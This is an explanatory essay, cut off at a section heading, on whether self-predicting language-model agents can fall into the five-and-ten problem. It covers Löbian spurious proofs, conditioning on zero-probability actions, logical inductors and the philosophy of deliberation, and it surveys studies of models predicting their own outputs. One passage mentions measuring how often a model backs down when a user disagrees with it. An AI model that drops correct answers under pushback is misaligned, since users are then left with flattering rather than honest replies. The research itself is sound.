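# Can language-model agents that predict their own actions fall into the five-and-ten problem?

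## The five-and-ten problem

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it ends up with, so it should take the ten. Yet several natural designs for an agent that can reason about itself lead it to take the five. In the best-known case, the agent does this on the basis of a valid mathematical proof.

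The five-and-ten problem arises from an agent's knowledge of its own actions. Most textbook agents are separate from the world they act on, like a video game player who presses buttons and watches the screen but never has to model themselves. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts this with an agent that is part of its environment. For that agent, which bill it takes is a fact about the world, and if it reasons well enough, it may be able to work out that fact before acting. To evaluate taking the other bill, it then has to reason about an action it already knows it won't take, and the standard tools of logic and probability handle such reasoning badly.

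People can predict their own actions without harm. Someone who knows they will take the ten, and tries to imagine taking the five, might think something silly like "I'd have to be blind". That belief does no harm because it is about the worse bill. The failure requires an agent that takes the five, knows that it does, and absurdly undervalues the ten. *5 and 10*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early work appeared, gives a plain-language version of the faulty reasoning: Suppose I take the five. I always choose the most money, so the five must be worth more than the ten. Therefore I should take the five.

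A counterfactual is a claim about what would follow from something that does not happen. Here, a *spurious counterfactual* is a false, low estimate of what an action would bring that persists because the agent does not take the action. A *five-and-ten failure* occurs when an agent takes a worse option because its knowledge of what it will do has distorted its estimate of the better one.

Demski and Garrabrant used the puzzle to expose a confusion about what "would happen if" means, not to forecast how machines will go wrong. The confusion arises even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum. Language models that can predict their own behaviour call into question the usual view that practical agents are safe from the problem because they never know their actions before choosing.

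### Conditioning and intervention

To compare actions, an agent needs a way to work out what it would get if it took each one. Decision theorists have two standard ways of doing this.

*Conditioning* treats the action as a fact that the agent has learned. The agent discards every possible world in which it does something else, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and calculates the expected payoff. The action therefore counts as evidence about the world as well as a cause of things in it. *Intervention* treats the action as set from outside. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the version built on Judea Pearl's causal graphs, where arrows run from causes to effects. The agent finds the node that stands for its own action, cuts the arrows leading into it, fixes its value, and works out the effects. The probabilities of everything upstream stay the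 same, so the agent doesn't treat its action as evidence about the world.

The two methods can disagree, as in a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein. A trading agent fears a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who predicts the agent perfectly and knows whether there is a scandal, may send it a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An agent that conditions on its action will pay when it gets the message, because given payment there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while given refusal there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. An agent that intervenes will refuse, because paying cannot change whether the scandal happened.

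Conditioning on its own actions can be useful to an agent, even though it seems unwise in the five-and-ten problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, and that treat their actions as evidence about the environment, including other agents. Such an agent can predict others more accurately by using its self-model, the part of its world model that predicts its own behaviour.

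With the two bills, intervention gives the right answer, because setting the action to "ten" makes the payoff ten whatever the agent believes about its own habits. But someone has to supply a graph with a node marked "my action". Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of the agent would contain no such node, only transistors or neurons, and that a model that leaves out the transistors may miss real effects, such as the agent overheating because an action takes so much computation. An agent with no ready-made boundary between itself and the world has to reason from "I take the ten" as it would from any other proposition, which is how the five-and-ten problem arises.

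### The proof form

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with two short programs. The agent, A, searches for proofs about what each choice leads to. The universe, U, pays out whatever the agent takes. Each program can refer to the full source code of both through quining, a standard programming trick.

```
Agent A():
    for a fixed time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
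        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                               return 10

Universe U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5
```

Given enough time to search for proofs, the agent always takes the five, even though its program looks sensible. The program takes the five only if it can prove that the five pays more, and one would expect no such proof to exist.

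Part of the reason is how classical logic defines the arrow. "X → Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. LessWrong's short definition of a spurious counterfactual uses the example of someone who knows they go left. For that person, "if I go right, I get −10" is true, and it would be true with any other number.

The rest of the reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. In words: if a formal system can prove that a proof of P would imply the truth of P, then the system can prove P. Writing □X for "X is provable", the theorem is

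□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem implies that even a trustworthy system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for the sentences P that it can prove outright.

The theorem rests on three conditions, which *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of logic course notes, sets out. If the system proves X, it also proves □X. It proves that □(X → Y) and □X together give □Y. And it proves that □X gives □□X. Add a sentence S that refers to itself, built so that S is equivalent to "□S → P", and the derivation is short:

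1. From S and the first two conditions, □S gives □(□S → P), and so □S and □□S together give □P.
2. By the third condition □S gives □□S, so □S alone gives □P.
3. By assumption the system proves □P → P. So it proves □S → P.
4. But "□S → P" is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S, and by the first condition it proves □S.
5. From □S and □S → P it proves P.

This also applies outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which meet the same conditions and become inconsistent once they can express self-referring sentences. The paper also presents two logics that avoid this result.

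Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". Suppose P has a proof short enough for the agent to find. The agent finds a proof with x greater than y, so it returns 5. The universe then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because "the agent takes 10" is false. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument relies only on the code of two short programs, so the agent's own proof system can carry it out too. The system can therefore prove □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. The agent finds that proof and takes 5.

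Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It seems circular, but every step is sound and the conclusion is true. "If the agent takes 10 it gets 10" is also true, and the two statements don't conflict because the agent does not take 10. The mistake is in the agent's design, which treats a material conditional as a statement about what would happen if the agent took 10. More time to think does not help, since an agent with too little time to find the spurious proof falls back on its default and gets ten dollars, while an agent with ample time gets five.

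### Where the problem came from

The programs above come from attempts to formalize updateless decision theory (UDT), and nobody intended them to take the five. In UDT, which Wei Dai proposed, an agent evaluates how well things would go given that its own algorithm follows a certain policy. Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes an agent that has access to its own source code and that of the world. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of theorems of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U". It then returns the action paired with the largest U it found.

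Benson-Tilsen (2014) concedes in *UDT with Known Search Order* that in a simple world, an agent could just plug each action into the world program and see what comes out. The more roundabout reasoning about itself was meant to let an agent recognize its copies by deduction and take into account that they will do whatever it does. Patrick LaVictoire made the connection to logic in an expository note, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the publisher of much of this work, introduced in *New report* (2015). LaVictoire wrote that Löb's theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

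A comment under Slepnev's 2010 post warned about agents that rely on a module to assign probabilities to logical statements. In its example, the world pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, but the module assigns 99% probability to both "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1, so scoring the module on how often it assigns high probability to false statements would never reveal the problem.

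Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs endanger UDT, and it supplied the first concrete case. Slepnev's agent receives a proof from a separate program, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. The separate program looks only for a proof that the bad action is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. So valid arguments can lead an agent to arbitrary actions even if it checks every argument.

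*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 workshop, traces the weakness to comparing actions. An agent that acts once it has proved "this action achieves the goal" reasons only about the action it actually takes, so the premise of its theorem is true and the theorem isn't vacuous. A maximizer must also assign values to the actions it rejects. Real agents seldom maximize in the strict sense, but the note describes a far more modest design, the "meliorizer", that fails in the same way. A meliorizer has a fallback option that it abandons only if it proves that something else is better. With the ten as its fallback, it can prove that taking the ten yields 1 and switch to the five, which makes the proof's conclusion vacuously true.

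### What the proof form requires

The spurious proof exists only if the agent can reason about its own program. Whether the proof leads the agent to choose badly depends on two details of that program.

The first is the length of the search. Löb's original theorem concerns proofs of any length, whereas a real program stops searching at some point. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version for reasoners with limited memory and speed. It applies once the limit on proof length is large enough, so limiting the search does not by itself prevent the problem.

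The order of the search matters too. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that their example is slightly rigged, because the program returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 by default, and this asymmetry leads it to take the five. An agent that searched short proofs first, and acted on whichever comparison it proved, would take the ten, because in such a simple universe the genuine proof that ten is better is very short. But that proof is easy to lengthen. Slepnev did this by adding a long, irrelevant computation to the branch of the universe that pays 10. The genuine proof has to work through the computation, while the spurious proof can ignore that branch and stay about as short as before.

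Benson-Tilsen studied a class of agents that have an idealized device for determining whether any given sentence is provable. For each action, these agents test possible payoffs one at a time and keep the first they can prove. Benson-Tilsen showed that their choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff they test first for each action. Such an agent takes the five if it starts from 5 for the five-dollar bill and 0 for the ten, but takes the ten if it starts from 10 for both.

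Benson-Tilsen also wrote out the Löbian argument line by line and marked the two steps that do not always go through. Both steps go from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find this proof", which requires the agent to know a good deal about the order in which it searches. The proof form therefore requires detailed self-knowledge. The agent must know its own source code, that it acts on what it proves, and something about how its search runs. It does not need to know its action at the outset, because it proves along the way that it takes the five.

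### The conditioning form

Replace proofs with probabilities and the problem changes shape. Suppose an agent that conditions is certain it will not take the ten. Write T for "the agent takes the ten" and B for any result of doing so. Then Pr(T) = 0, so Pr(B and T) = 0 as well, and

Pr(B | T) = Pr(B and T) / Pr(T) = 0/0.

If an agent is certain it will take the five, the expected payoff of taking the ten is undefined, because calculating it means conditioning on an event of probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant note that an idealized agent easily reaches this certainty. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including truths about what a known, deterministic program outputs, so an ideal reasoner that knows its own source code is certain of its action before it acts. Benson-Tilsen explicitly links this to the proof form of the problem, noting that once UDT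 uses probabilities, the problem of spurious counterfactuals becomes the problem of conditioning on events of probability zero.

A formula gives no answer at 0/0, but a trained predictor would still output a number, and the question is what constrains that number. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises this issue for Scientist AI, a proposed question-answering system that people could ask about hypothetical situations. If a hypothetical directly contradicts the system's training data, any probability could look valid.

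The estimate can also be well defined but badly wrong. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse action and would take the better one only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. For illustration, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.001 to taking the ten, all of it from such faults, and a fault does 8 dollars' worth of other damage on average. The agent then expects 10 − 8 = 2 dollars if it takes the ten and 5 dollars if it takes the five, so it takes the five, as predicted. Every probability in the calculation is correct, but the 2 dollars includes damage from the fault that would cause this agent to take the ten. A healthy agent that took the ten would get the full 10 dollars, so the 2 is the wrong figure to use when deciding whether to take it.

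The conditioning form requires much less self-knowledge than the proof form. The agent does not have to read source code or prove a theorem. It needs only a *self-prediction*, a probability for what it will do, formed before it acts, which a record of its past behaviour could supply. An action's expected payoff is undefined only if the agent gives that action a probability of exactly zero, but a low probability is enough to make the payoff misleading if the agent expects to take the action only in unusual cases.

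### The learning form

An agent that learns from experience might be expected to find out sooner or later that the ten pays ten. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that it may never do so. A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a kind of betting market, in which traders who bet well grow rich and gain influence over the prices. Garrabrant's agent faces the two bills again and again. In round n it consults the market and chooses

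A = 5 if E(U | A = 5) > E(U | A = 10), and A = 10 otherwise,

where E is the market's expectation and the utility U is the sum taken divided by ten, so that the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. Its bets keep the expected utility of taking the five at about 0.5 and of taking the ten at about 0, so the agent takes the five. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about the five were accurate and its bets about the ten are void unless the agent takes the ten. It can do the same in the next round, and the agent's choices converge on five. Garrabrant regards the spurious proofs in the earlier work as another example of the same phenomenon.

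Garrabrant proved only that some logical inductor behaves like this, one with a hostile trader written into its starting conditions. Sam Eisenstat, replying in the comments, called this kind of reasoning close to worst-case analysis and noted that this example can be fixed. An inductor that gives probability 1 to whatever it has already proved, and keeps its beliefs logically consistent, would value the two bills correctly. But the fix works because the payoffs here are provable, and Garrabrant's agent was meant for problems where they are not and it has to generalize from experience.

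Another commenter suggested a lighter fix, in which the market always assigns each action at least some small probability. Eisenstat replied that this would not cost the trader any money, because the bad bets lose only if the agent sometimes actually takes the ten. In the cosmic-ray case, by contrast, the agent's probabilities were already correct, and more data on cosmic rays would only have confirmed them.

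Of the three forms, the learning form requires the least self-knowledge, and arguably none. A diner who wrongly thinks a restaurant is bad, and so never eats there, is stuck in the same way without predicting anything about their own behaviour. This ordinary trap becomes a five-and-ten failure when the low estimate is linked to the agent's expectation of its own choice. Garrabrant's trader has such a link, since it can be wrong about the ten without loss only because the agent will not take it.

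## The reply that practical agents do not know their actions in advance

A common response to the five-and-ten problem is that it cannot affect any agent we could build. All three forms of the failure depend on the agent having some view of what it will do before it acts. According to this *bounded-reasoner reply*, real agents are safe because their limited knowledge and computing power prevent them from ever knowing their actions before choosing.

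People give different reasons for thinking that practical agents do not know their actions in advance. Some think an agent can find out what it will do only by deciding. Others point out that an agent cannot run a full simulation of itself faster than it runs. Several philosophers hold that deliberating about an action is incompatible with predicting it.

### Finding out by deciding

An agent compares actions because it doesn't yet know which one it will take. If it knew, it would have no reason to keep comparing. So from the agent's point of view, "what if I took the ten?" is an open question and involves no counterfactual.

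In an online forum exchange, one commenter argued that practical agents do not know their actions in advance. Another corrected this by saying that the agent has to be ignorant of which action is best, which is different from being ignorant of which action it will take. An agent that does whatever it knows it will do would shoot itself if someone told it that it was about to and it believed them. A third participant compared this to a calculator whose job is to display "whatever I display for 2 + 2". Any number it displayed would be correct, whereas a calculator that has to work out 2 + 2 must display 4.

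The first commenter replied that agents don't have to believe what others tell them about their future behavior, and should often treat such claims as attempts at manipulation. This is a fair answer for predictions made by others, but it helps less when the agent makes a prediction from its own records, which it has no particular reason to distrust.

An agent can know which action it will take without knowing which action is best. A commuter who has driven the same road for years can predict tomorrow's route without knowing which route is fastest. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent correctly predicts what it will do but is wrong about what is best. Not knowing the best action is therefore part of the failure and can't prevent it.

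The remaining part of the argument is about timing. The first commenter was thinking of the split second between deciding and moving, when people often know what they are about to do. Knowing that late is harmless, because the agent has already compared its options. But an agent with a record of its past choices can predict its action before it starts comparing.

### Simulating oneself

No agent has the computing power to predict its decision by running a complete copy of itself as part of making that decision. Suppose the agent takes T steps to decide. The copy also needs T steps, and the agent needs at least one more to read the result, so T would have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about memory. To model its environment in every detail, an agent would have to model itself in every detail, and that self-model would be as big as the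 whole agent.

This argument is sound, but it rules out only prediction by step-by-step simulation. Astronomers predict eclipses without simulating every atom in the moon. If the last line of a program multiplies the result by zero, a programmer knows the output without running it. The spurious proof is a similar shortcut, because the agent proves that it takes the five without retracing each step of its own search.

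Demski and Garrabrant argue that limited reasoning does not make an agent safe. An ideal reasoner is bound to know its own action, but a limited one may still work it out. Giving up logical omniscience (certainty about every logical truth) therefore makes the problem avoidable but does not remove it. They also argue that some remaining uncertainty is not enough to protect the agent. An AI might know its source code perfectly but can't know its hardware perfectly. Even so, an agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95%.

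The bounded-reasoner reply also does not address the original five-and-ten problem, because the reply is relevant only to forecasts about working systems and the problem was not meant as one. Even if no practical agent knows its next action, it is still an open question what makes an answer to "what if I took the ten?" correct.

For some agents, accurate self-prediction is impossible however much computing power they have. Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that a free agent's action will sometimes be unpredictable even to someone with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent does not choose at random. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that resolves to do the opposite of whatever it is told it will do. A predictor can be right about such an agent only if it doesn't reveal its prediction to the agent. Agents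 that defy predictions show that self-knowledge has limits, but those limits don't protect an agent that takes the five partly because it expects to.

### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that I can treat an action as something to decide or something to forecast, but not both at once. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions. According to the weak thesis, an agent choosing among options does not give any of them a probability of zero or one. Under the strong thesis, it gives them no probabilities at all. Many philosophers have held some form of the weak thesis. The main defenders of the strong thesis are Levi and Wolfgang Spohn. Spohn thought nearly everyone would find it absurd to assign probabilities to things under one's control.

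Levi applies the strong thesis only to the choice an agent is making now, and allows the agent to make predictions about its later choices and about other people. Even so, if the thesis were true of every possible agent, the conditioning form of the five-and-ten problem could not arise, because an agent would have no prediction of its current choice to condition on.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives the most developed argument for the strong thesis. The two bills can illustrate it. Suppose an agent that prefers the ten has some probability for taking it. Levi assumes that probabilities are betting rates, so that an agent with probability 0.7 for rain would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Now offer the agent a ticket that costs P dollars and pays one dollar if the agent takes the ten. It has four options, with these payoffs:

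| | Buy the ticket | Don't buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the ten | 10 + 1 − P | 10 |
| Take the five | 5 − P | 5 |

At any price up to a dollar, taking the ten and buying the ticket is at least as good as anything else. The agent should pay up to a dollar, so its betting rate is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that it will take the ten. But on the weak thesis, an action that an agent is certain it won't take is not an option, so the five was never an option. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the agent's options are always exactly those that the principles of rational choice permit, and the principles never rule anything out. To avoid this result, Levi concludes that agents should not assign probabilities to their options.

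Rabinowicz objects to the step about the ticket. An agent may be willing to buy the ticket and take the ten as a package, but unwilling to buy the ticket alone if it has any doubt that it will go on to take the ten. Rabinowicz compares this to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to swerve and accelerate but not to accelerate without being sure of swerving. Levi answers that the package is one of the options, so there can be no doubt that the agent will go on to take the ten, and that an agent that considers the ticket alone has stopped deliberating about the bills.

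I think Rabinowicz has the stronger case, because the opposing argument shows at most that an agent has no sensible betting rate for its own action.

 

Betting rates differ from probabilities whenever a bet changes the chance of the event being bet on. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives the example of someone who is highly confident of falling asleep tonight, but is then kept awake until five in the morning by a bet that pays a million dollars for falling asleep.

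Hájek also objects to a later step. An agent can be certain that it will choose rationally without knowing which choice is rational, and it deliberates to find out. Only an ideal reasoner sees the answer immediately, and it has no need to deliberate. This objection uses the bounded-reasoner reply's own premise against it. An agent whose reasoning is limited can be unsure what it will conclude, and so can have probabilities for its options.

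The best argument against the strong thesis, made by Hájek, is that an agent usually has plenty of evidence about what it will choose, such as its own past choices in similar situations. Onlookers may use this evidence, and the agent also knows its own leanings, so it would be odd if the agent alone could have no opinion. Suppose you form probabilities for what someone will do from what you know of their options, tastes and habits, and then discover that this person is you. On the strong thesis your probabilities should vanish, although you have lost no evidence. The thesis would also rule out probabilities for some events that depend on your choice. If you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and you are sure that your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq, you could have no probability for her worrying either.

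Spohn has a simpler argument that agents have no use for probabilities of their own actions, because people choose the action they like most, however likely they were to choose it. Rabinowicz replies that such probabilities can at least help an agent decide where to direct its effort, since an unattractive option that it is unlikely to choose deserves little thought. They have a larger role in Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, which Hájek describes. In that model, the agent calculates expected payoffs using its current probabilities for its own options, raises the probability of those that look better than the status quo, and repeats this until it is virtually certain of one.

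### A rule about using predictions

The two sides partly agree. Levi accepts that a deliberating agent could assign probabilities to its options, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation and insists that they must not help determine an option's expected value. The philosopher James Joyce rejects Levi's thesis and thinks agents need beliefs about their own actions. But Joyce agrees that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this", and that an action's probability must not enter into the expected utility of that action or any other.

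Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, conclude that the disagreement between Levi and Joyce is mostly about words. They also describe an easily built counterexample to the strong thesis, a person who carries a digital assistant that predicts their choices from their restaurant bookings and shopping history. If the person and the assistant count as one agent, that agent has evidence-based probabilities for the choice it is making. Liu and Price have some sympathy with the view that such a composite is not really an agent, but it behaves the same way whether or not we call it one.

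So the most defensible form of the thesis is a rule about how to use predictions. Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes it as the view that it is not rational to take predictions of your own choice into account while you deliberate. Others have proposed similar rules for people who build formal models. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, derives Levi's and Spohn's limits from a ban on circular reasoning about choices, modeled on the bans that Bertrand Russell and others used against logical paradoxes. Gilboa, in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, starts from the argument that two identical, rational players should cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Gilboa suggests that the example may reveal an inconsistency in standard models of knowledge and decision, and that modelers should be careful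 not to assume that agents know their own choices.

An agent in the conditioning form of the five-and-ten problem breaks this rule because its expectation of taking the five affects its estimate of the value of taking the ten. The philosophers argue that a rational agent would not reason like this, but someone could still build a machine that does.

Levi's preferred theories avoid part of the problem because they evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option, and never need a probability for the option itself. Hájek likewise prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. An agent built this way never has to divide zero by zero, but it still needs a sensible estimate of what taking the ten would pay, and the rules of probability alone don't guarantee one.

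### A sender that knows its own protocol

This kind of problem has come up in ordinary computer science, with no superhuman reasoner involved. In a "knowledge-based program", what a process does depends on what it knows. Designers use these programs to specify how computers on a network should communicate. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses (preliminary version 1998), shows how a reasonable-looking knowledge-based program can go wrong.

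A sender wants to get one bit, a 0 or a 1, to a receiver. The network delivers every message, and each takes exactly five rounds to arrive. If the sender repeats the bit until it receives an acknowledgment, it sends ten messages, because the round trip takes ten rounds. If it stops as soon as it knows that the bit has arrived, it sends five. But one message is clearly enough, so the natural improvement is:

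```
if the sender knows that the receiver will eventually get the bit:
    do nothing
otherwise:
    send the bit
```

But in this framework the sender knows its own protocol. If the protocol has it send the bit in the first round, it already knows that the receiver will get the bit, so it should do nothing. The same is true of any later round. If the protocol never has it send the bit, the receiver will never get it, so the sender should send it. The sender should therefore send the bit exactly if it never will, and no actual program can do that. Halpern and Moses had used this program in a draft of an earlier work with two colleagues, and it took them several months to notice the problem.

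Having the sender test whether the receiver will get the bit *if the sender does nothing* does not fix the problem when "if" has its classical-logic meaning. The reason is familiar from the spurious proof. Whenever the sender is about to send, it knows that "the sender does nothing" is false, so the conditional is automatically true and the sender should do nothing.

Halpern and Moses solve this by giving the sender real counterfactuals. They enlarge the set of possible histories to include ones in which the sender departs from its protocol, and rank those as less plausible than the histories in which it complies. The sender now believes that it will follow its protocol, but it can still evaluate what would happen in the most similar history where it does nothing. Before the first message, the bit would never arrive in that history, so the sender sends it. After that, the bit would arrive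 even if the sender did nothing more, so it stops after one message. The designers have to decide which histories count as most similar, and Halpern and Moses found no guidance on this in the philosophical literature.

They also mention that weakening the sender's knowledge of its own protocol would remove the contradiction. This amounts to adopting the bounded-reasoner reply as a design choice, but they did not see how to do it while keeping the features that make knowledge-based programs attractive.

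The sender does not commit a five-and-ten failure, since it never settles on a worse action. Its specification has no consistent implementation, and a designer can discover that before anything runs. But the example shows that an agent can know its own action in advance without simulating itself or proving anything about its source code. The sender had this knowledge because of the framework its designers chose.

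### How self-prediction revives the problem

A language model that can predict its own behavior would have another source of such knowledge, acquired in training. The argument that this brings the five-and-ten problem back has four premises:

1. The agent accurately predicts its action before it chooses.
2. The prediction is strong enough to spoil the agent's estimate of the other action.
3. The agent evaluates its options by conditioning, within the same model that holds the prediction.
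4. Nothing corrects the bad estimate.

If all four conditions hold and the agent expects to take the worse action, it can keep taking that action indefinitely. It may not, because a spoiled estimate of the other action's value can also be too high, and the agent will then try that action and learn what it is worth. The accuracy of the agent's prediction matters for a similar reason, since an agent that wrongly expects to take the five will take the ten and see the result.

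Those who think that an agent learns its action only by deciding deny premise 1. So do those who argue that self-simulation is impossible, although their argument works only against agents that can't predict themselves with less computation than a full simulation. Those who appeal to leftover uncertainty about hardware can accept premise 1 and deny premise 2. The weak thesis also counts against premise 2, but only where the damage requires complete certainty, which it does not in the cosmic-ray case.

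The strong thesis conflicts with premise 1 if it is a claim about what agents are able to do. Levi and Joyce come closest to agreeing when it is read instead as a rule about good reasoning. That rule is compatible with premise 1 but is an objection to premise 3, because it requires an agent to evaluate its options without using its predictions about which one it will choose. An agent could be designed to meet this requirement. Rabinowicz describes a mind with separate modules for beliefs and choices, in which the choice module has no access to the belief module's predictions about the current choice. Anyone who relies on this defense has to show that a given agent has such a barrier.

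None of these versions of the reply gives a reason to deny premise 4. Such a reason would have to show that the agent sometimes takes the ten anyway, or that it can learn what the ten pays another way, such as by watching someone else take it.

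## How well language models predict their own behaviour

The argument's first premise is that the agent accurately predicts its action before choosing it. Researchers have tested whether language models can do this, and they disagree, partly because they use "self-prediction" to mean four different things.

Some studies ask a model how it would respond to a particular prompt, then give it that prompt in a fresh conversation and compare its prediction with its actual response. Others ask about a tendency, such as how often the model backs down when a user disagrees with it, and compare the stated rate with the measured one. A third group looks for signs of the coming answer in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes before producing each word. These studies usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect such signs. A fourth group lets the model send a prompt to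 a copy of itself and read the reply.

An agent that is about to choose doesn't have access to all of these predictions. When it reasons in writing, it can predict its choice or its habits, and the prediction then becomes part of the text it works from. A probe's reading goes to the person running the probe. Later computation in the model could use the information that the probe detects, but that doesn't show that the model treats it as a forecast. An agent gets a copy's reply only if it has a tool for calling the copy and uses it.

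Most of the experiments on stated predictions also forbid the model to reason in writing first, because otherwise it could write out its answer and then describe it. They therefore measure what a model can predict when asked, not how often an agent makes such predictions unasked while deciding.

### Predicting a single answer

The best-known evidence that models can predict themselves comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*. They showed a model a prompt, such as a sequence of animals to continue, and asked about a property of the answer it would give. The property might be the answer's second character, whether the answer would be an even number, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. To get the true answers, they gave the model the prompt alone in a separate conversation, with the randomness in its output turned off. They then fine-tuned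 the model (trained it further) on 30,000 of these questions with their true answers, drawn from six datasets, and kept another six datasets for testing.

Before this training, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 32.6% of the test questions right, about as many as it would have by always guessing the most common answer. Afterwards it got 49.4% right.

The model might only have learned patterns that another model could learn from the same record of its behaviour. To check, the researchers trained a second model on that record. Meta's Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama with only 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More data did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

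Two further results suggest that the predictions draw on the same process that produces the answers. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, yet the trained models' predictions also reflected how likely the other answers were. In one test, a measure of the error in these probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 for a model trained to predict itself, but only to 21.3 for a model trained to predict another model. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from a different model. This training included no questions about how GPT-4o would now behave. Where its answers changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old answer 21.7% of the time.

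Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would say and then identifying the relevant property of that answer. This is compatible with the argument that no agent can run a full copy of itself while deciding, because the model only has to work out a word or two, and it does so in a separate conversation from the one in which it answers.

Self-simulation would also explain where the method failed. The trained models could not predict properties that depend on a longer output, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o did not beat simple guessing even on the third word of its answer. The training also did not consistently help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model. About half the predictions were still wrong on the questions where training did help.

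Picking up a bill takes one word, but many current agents reason at length before they act. For them, premise 1 requires a prediction of where the reasoning will end. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built a benchmark with a task of exactly this kind. They generated ethical dilemmas with two possible actions, A and B, and kept those on which three judge models disagreed. For each dilemma they collected three pairs of probabilities from the same model:

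- *p*, how often it chose A or B after written reasoning, averaged over ten runs
- *p′*, what it predicted, without written reasoning, that it would eventually choose
- *p\**, its gut answer, meaning what it chose when it had to answer the dilemma straight away

The gut answer is there because a model that never changes its mind could "predict" its verdict just by answering the question. To count as a forecast, *p′* has to be closer to *p* than *p\** is. The researchers measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate:

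KL(p ‖ q) = p(A) ln[p(A)/q(A)] + p(B) ln[p(B)/q(B)].

Suppose a model chooses A 90% of the time after reasoning, predicts that it will do so 80% of the time, and gives A as its gut answer 50% of the time. The divergence from its choices after reasoning is about 0.04 for the prediction and 0.37 for the gut answer, so the model predicted most of the effect of its reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the researchers had not trained to predict itself, predicted the verdict it would reach after reasoning. On average, its prediction was much closer to that verdict than its gut answer was. This is the most direct support for premise 1 in a model that deliberates, because the model predicted the result of its reasoning without doing the reasoning first.

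Another explanation is that asking the model to predict its eventual choice makes its quick answer more careful. The benchmark's analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, gives some support to this. Asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma, and copying this attention pattern into a run with the plain question reproduced about 24% of the difference between the two answers. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that the wider attention leads to a broader analysis, like the one the model would produce when reasoning in writing. If so, the model predicts its choice by analysing the dilemma rather than its own behaviour. Its predictions are just as accurate either way, but they would then fail where its written reasoning reliably goes wrong and its careful quick answer doesn't.

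### Predicting a tendency

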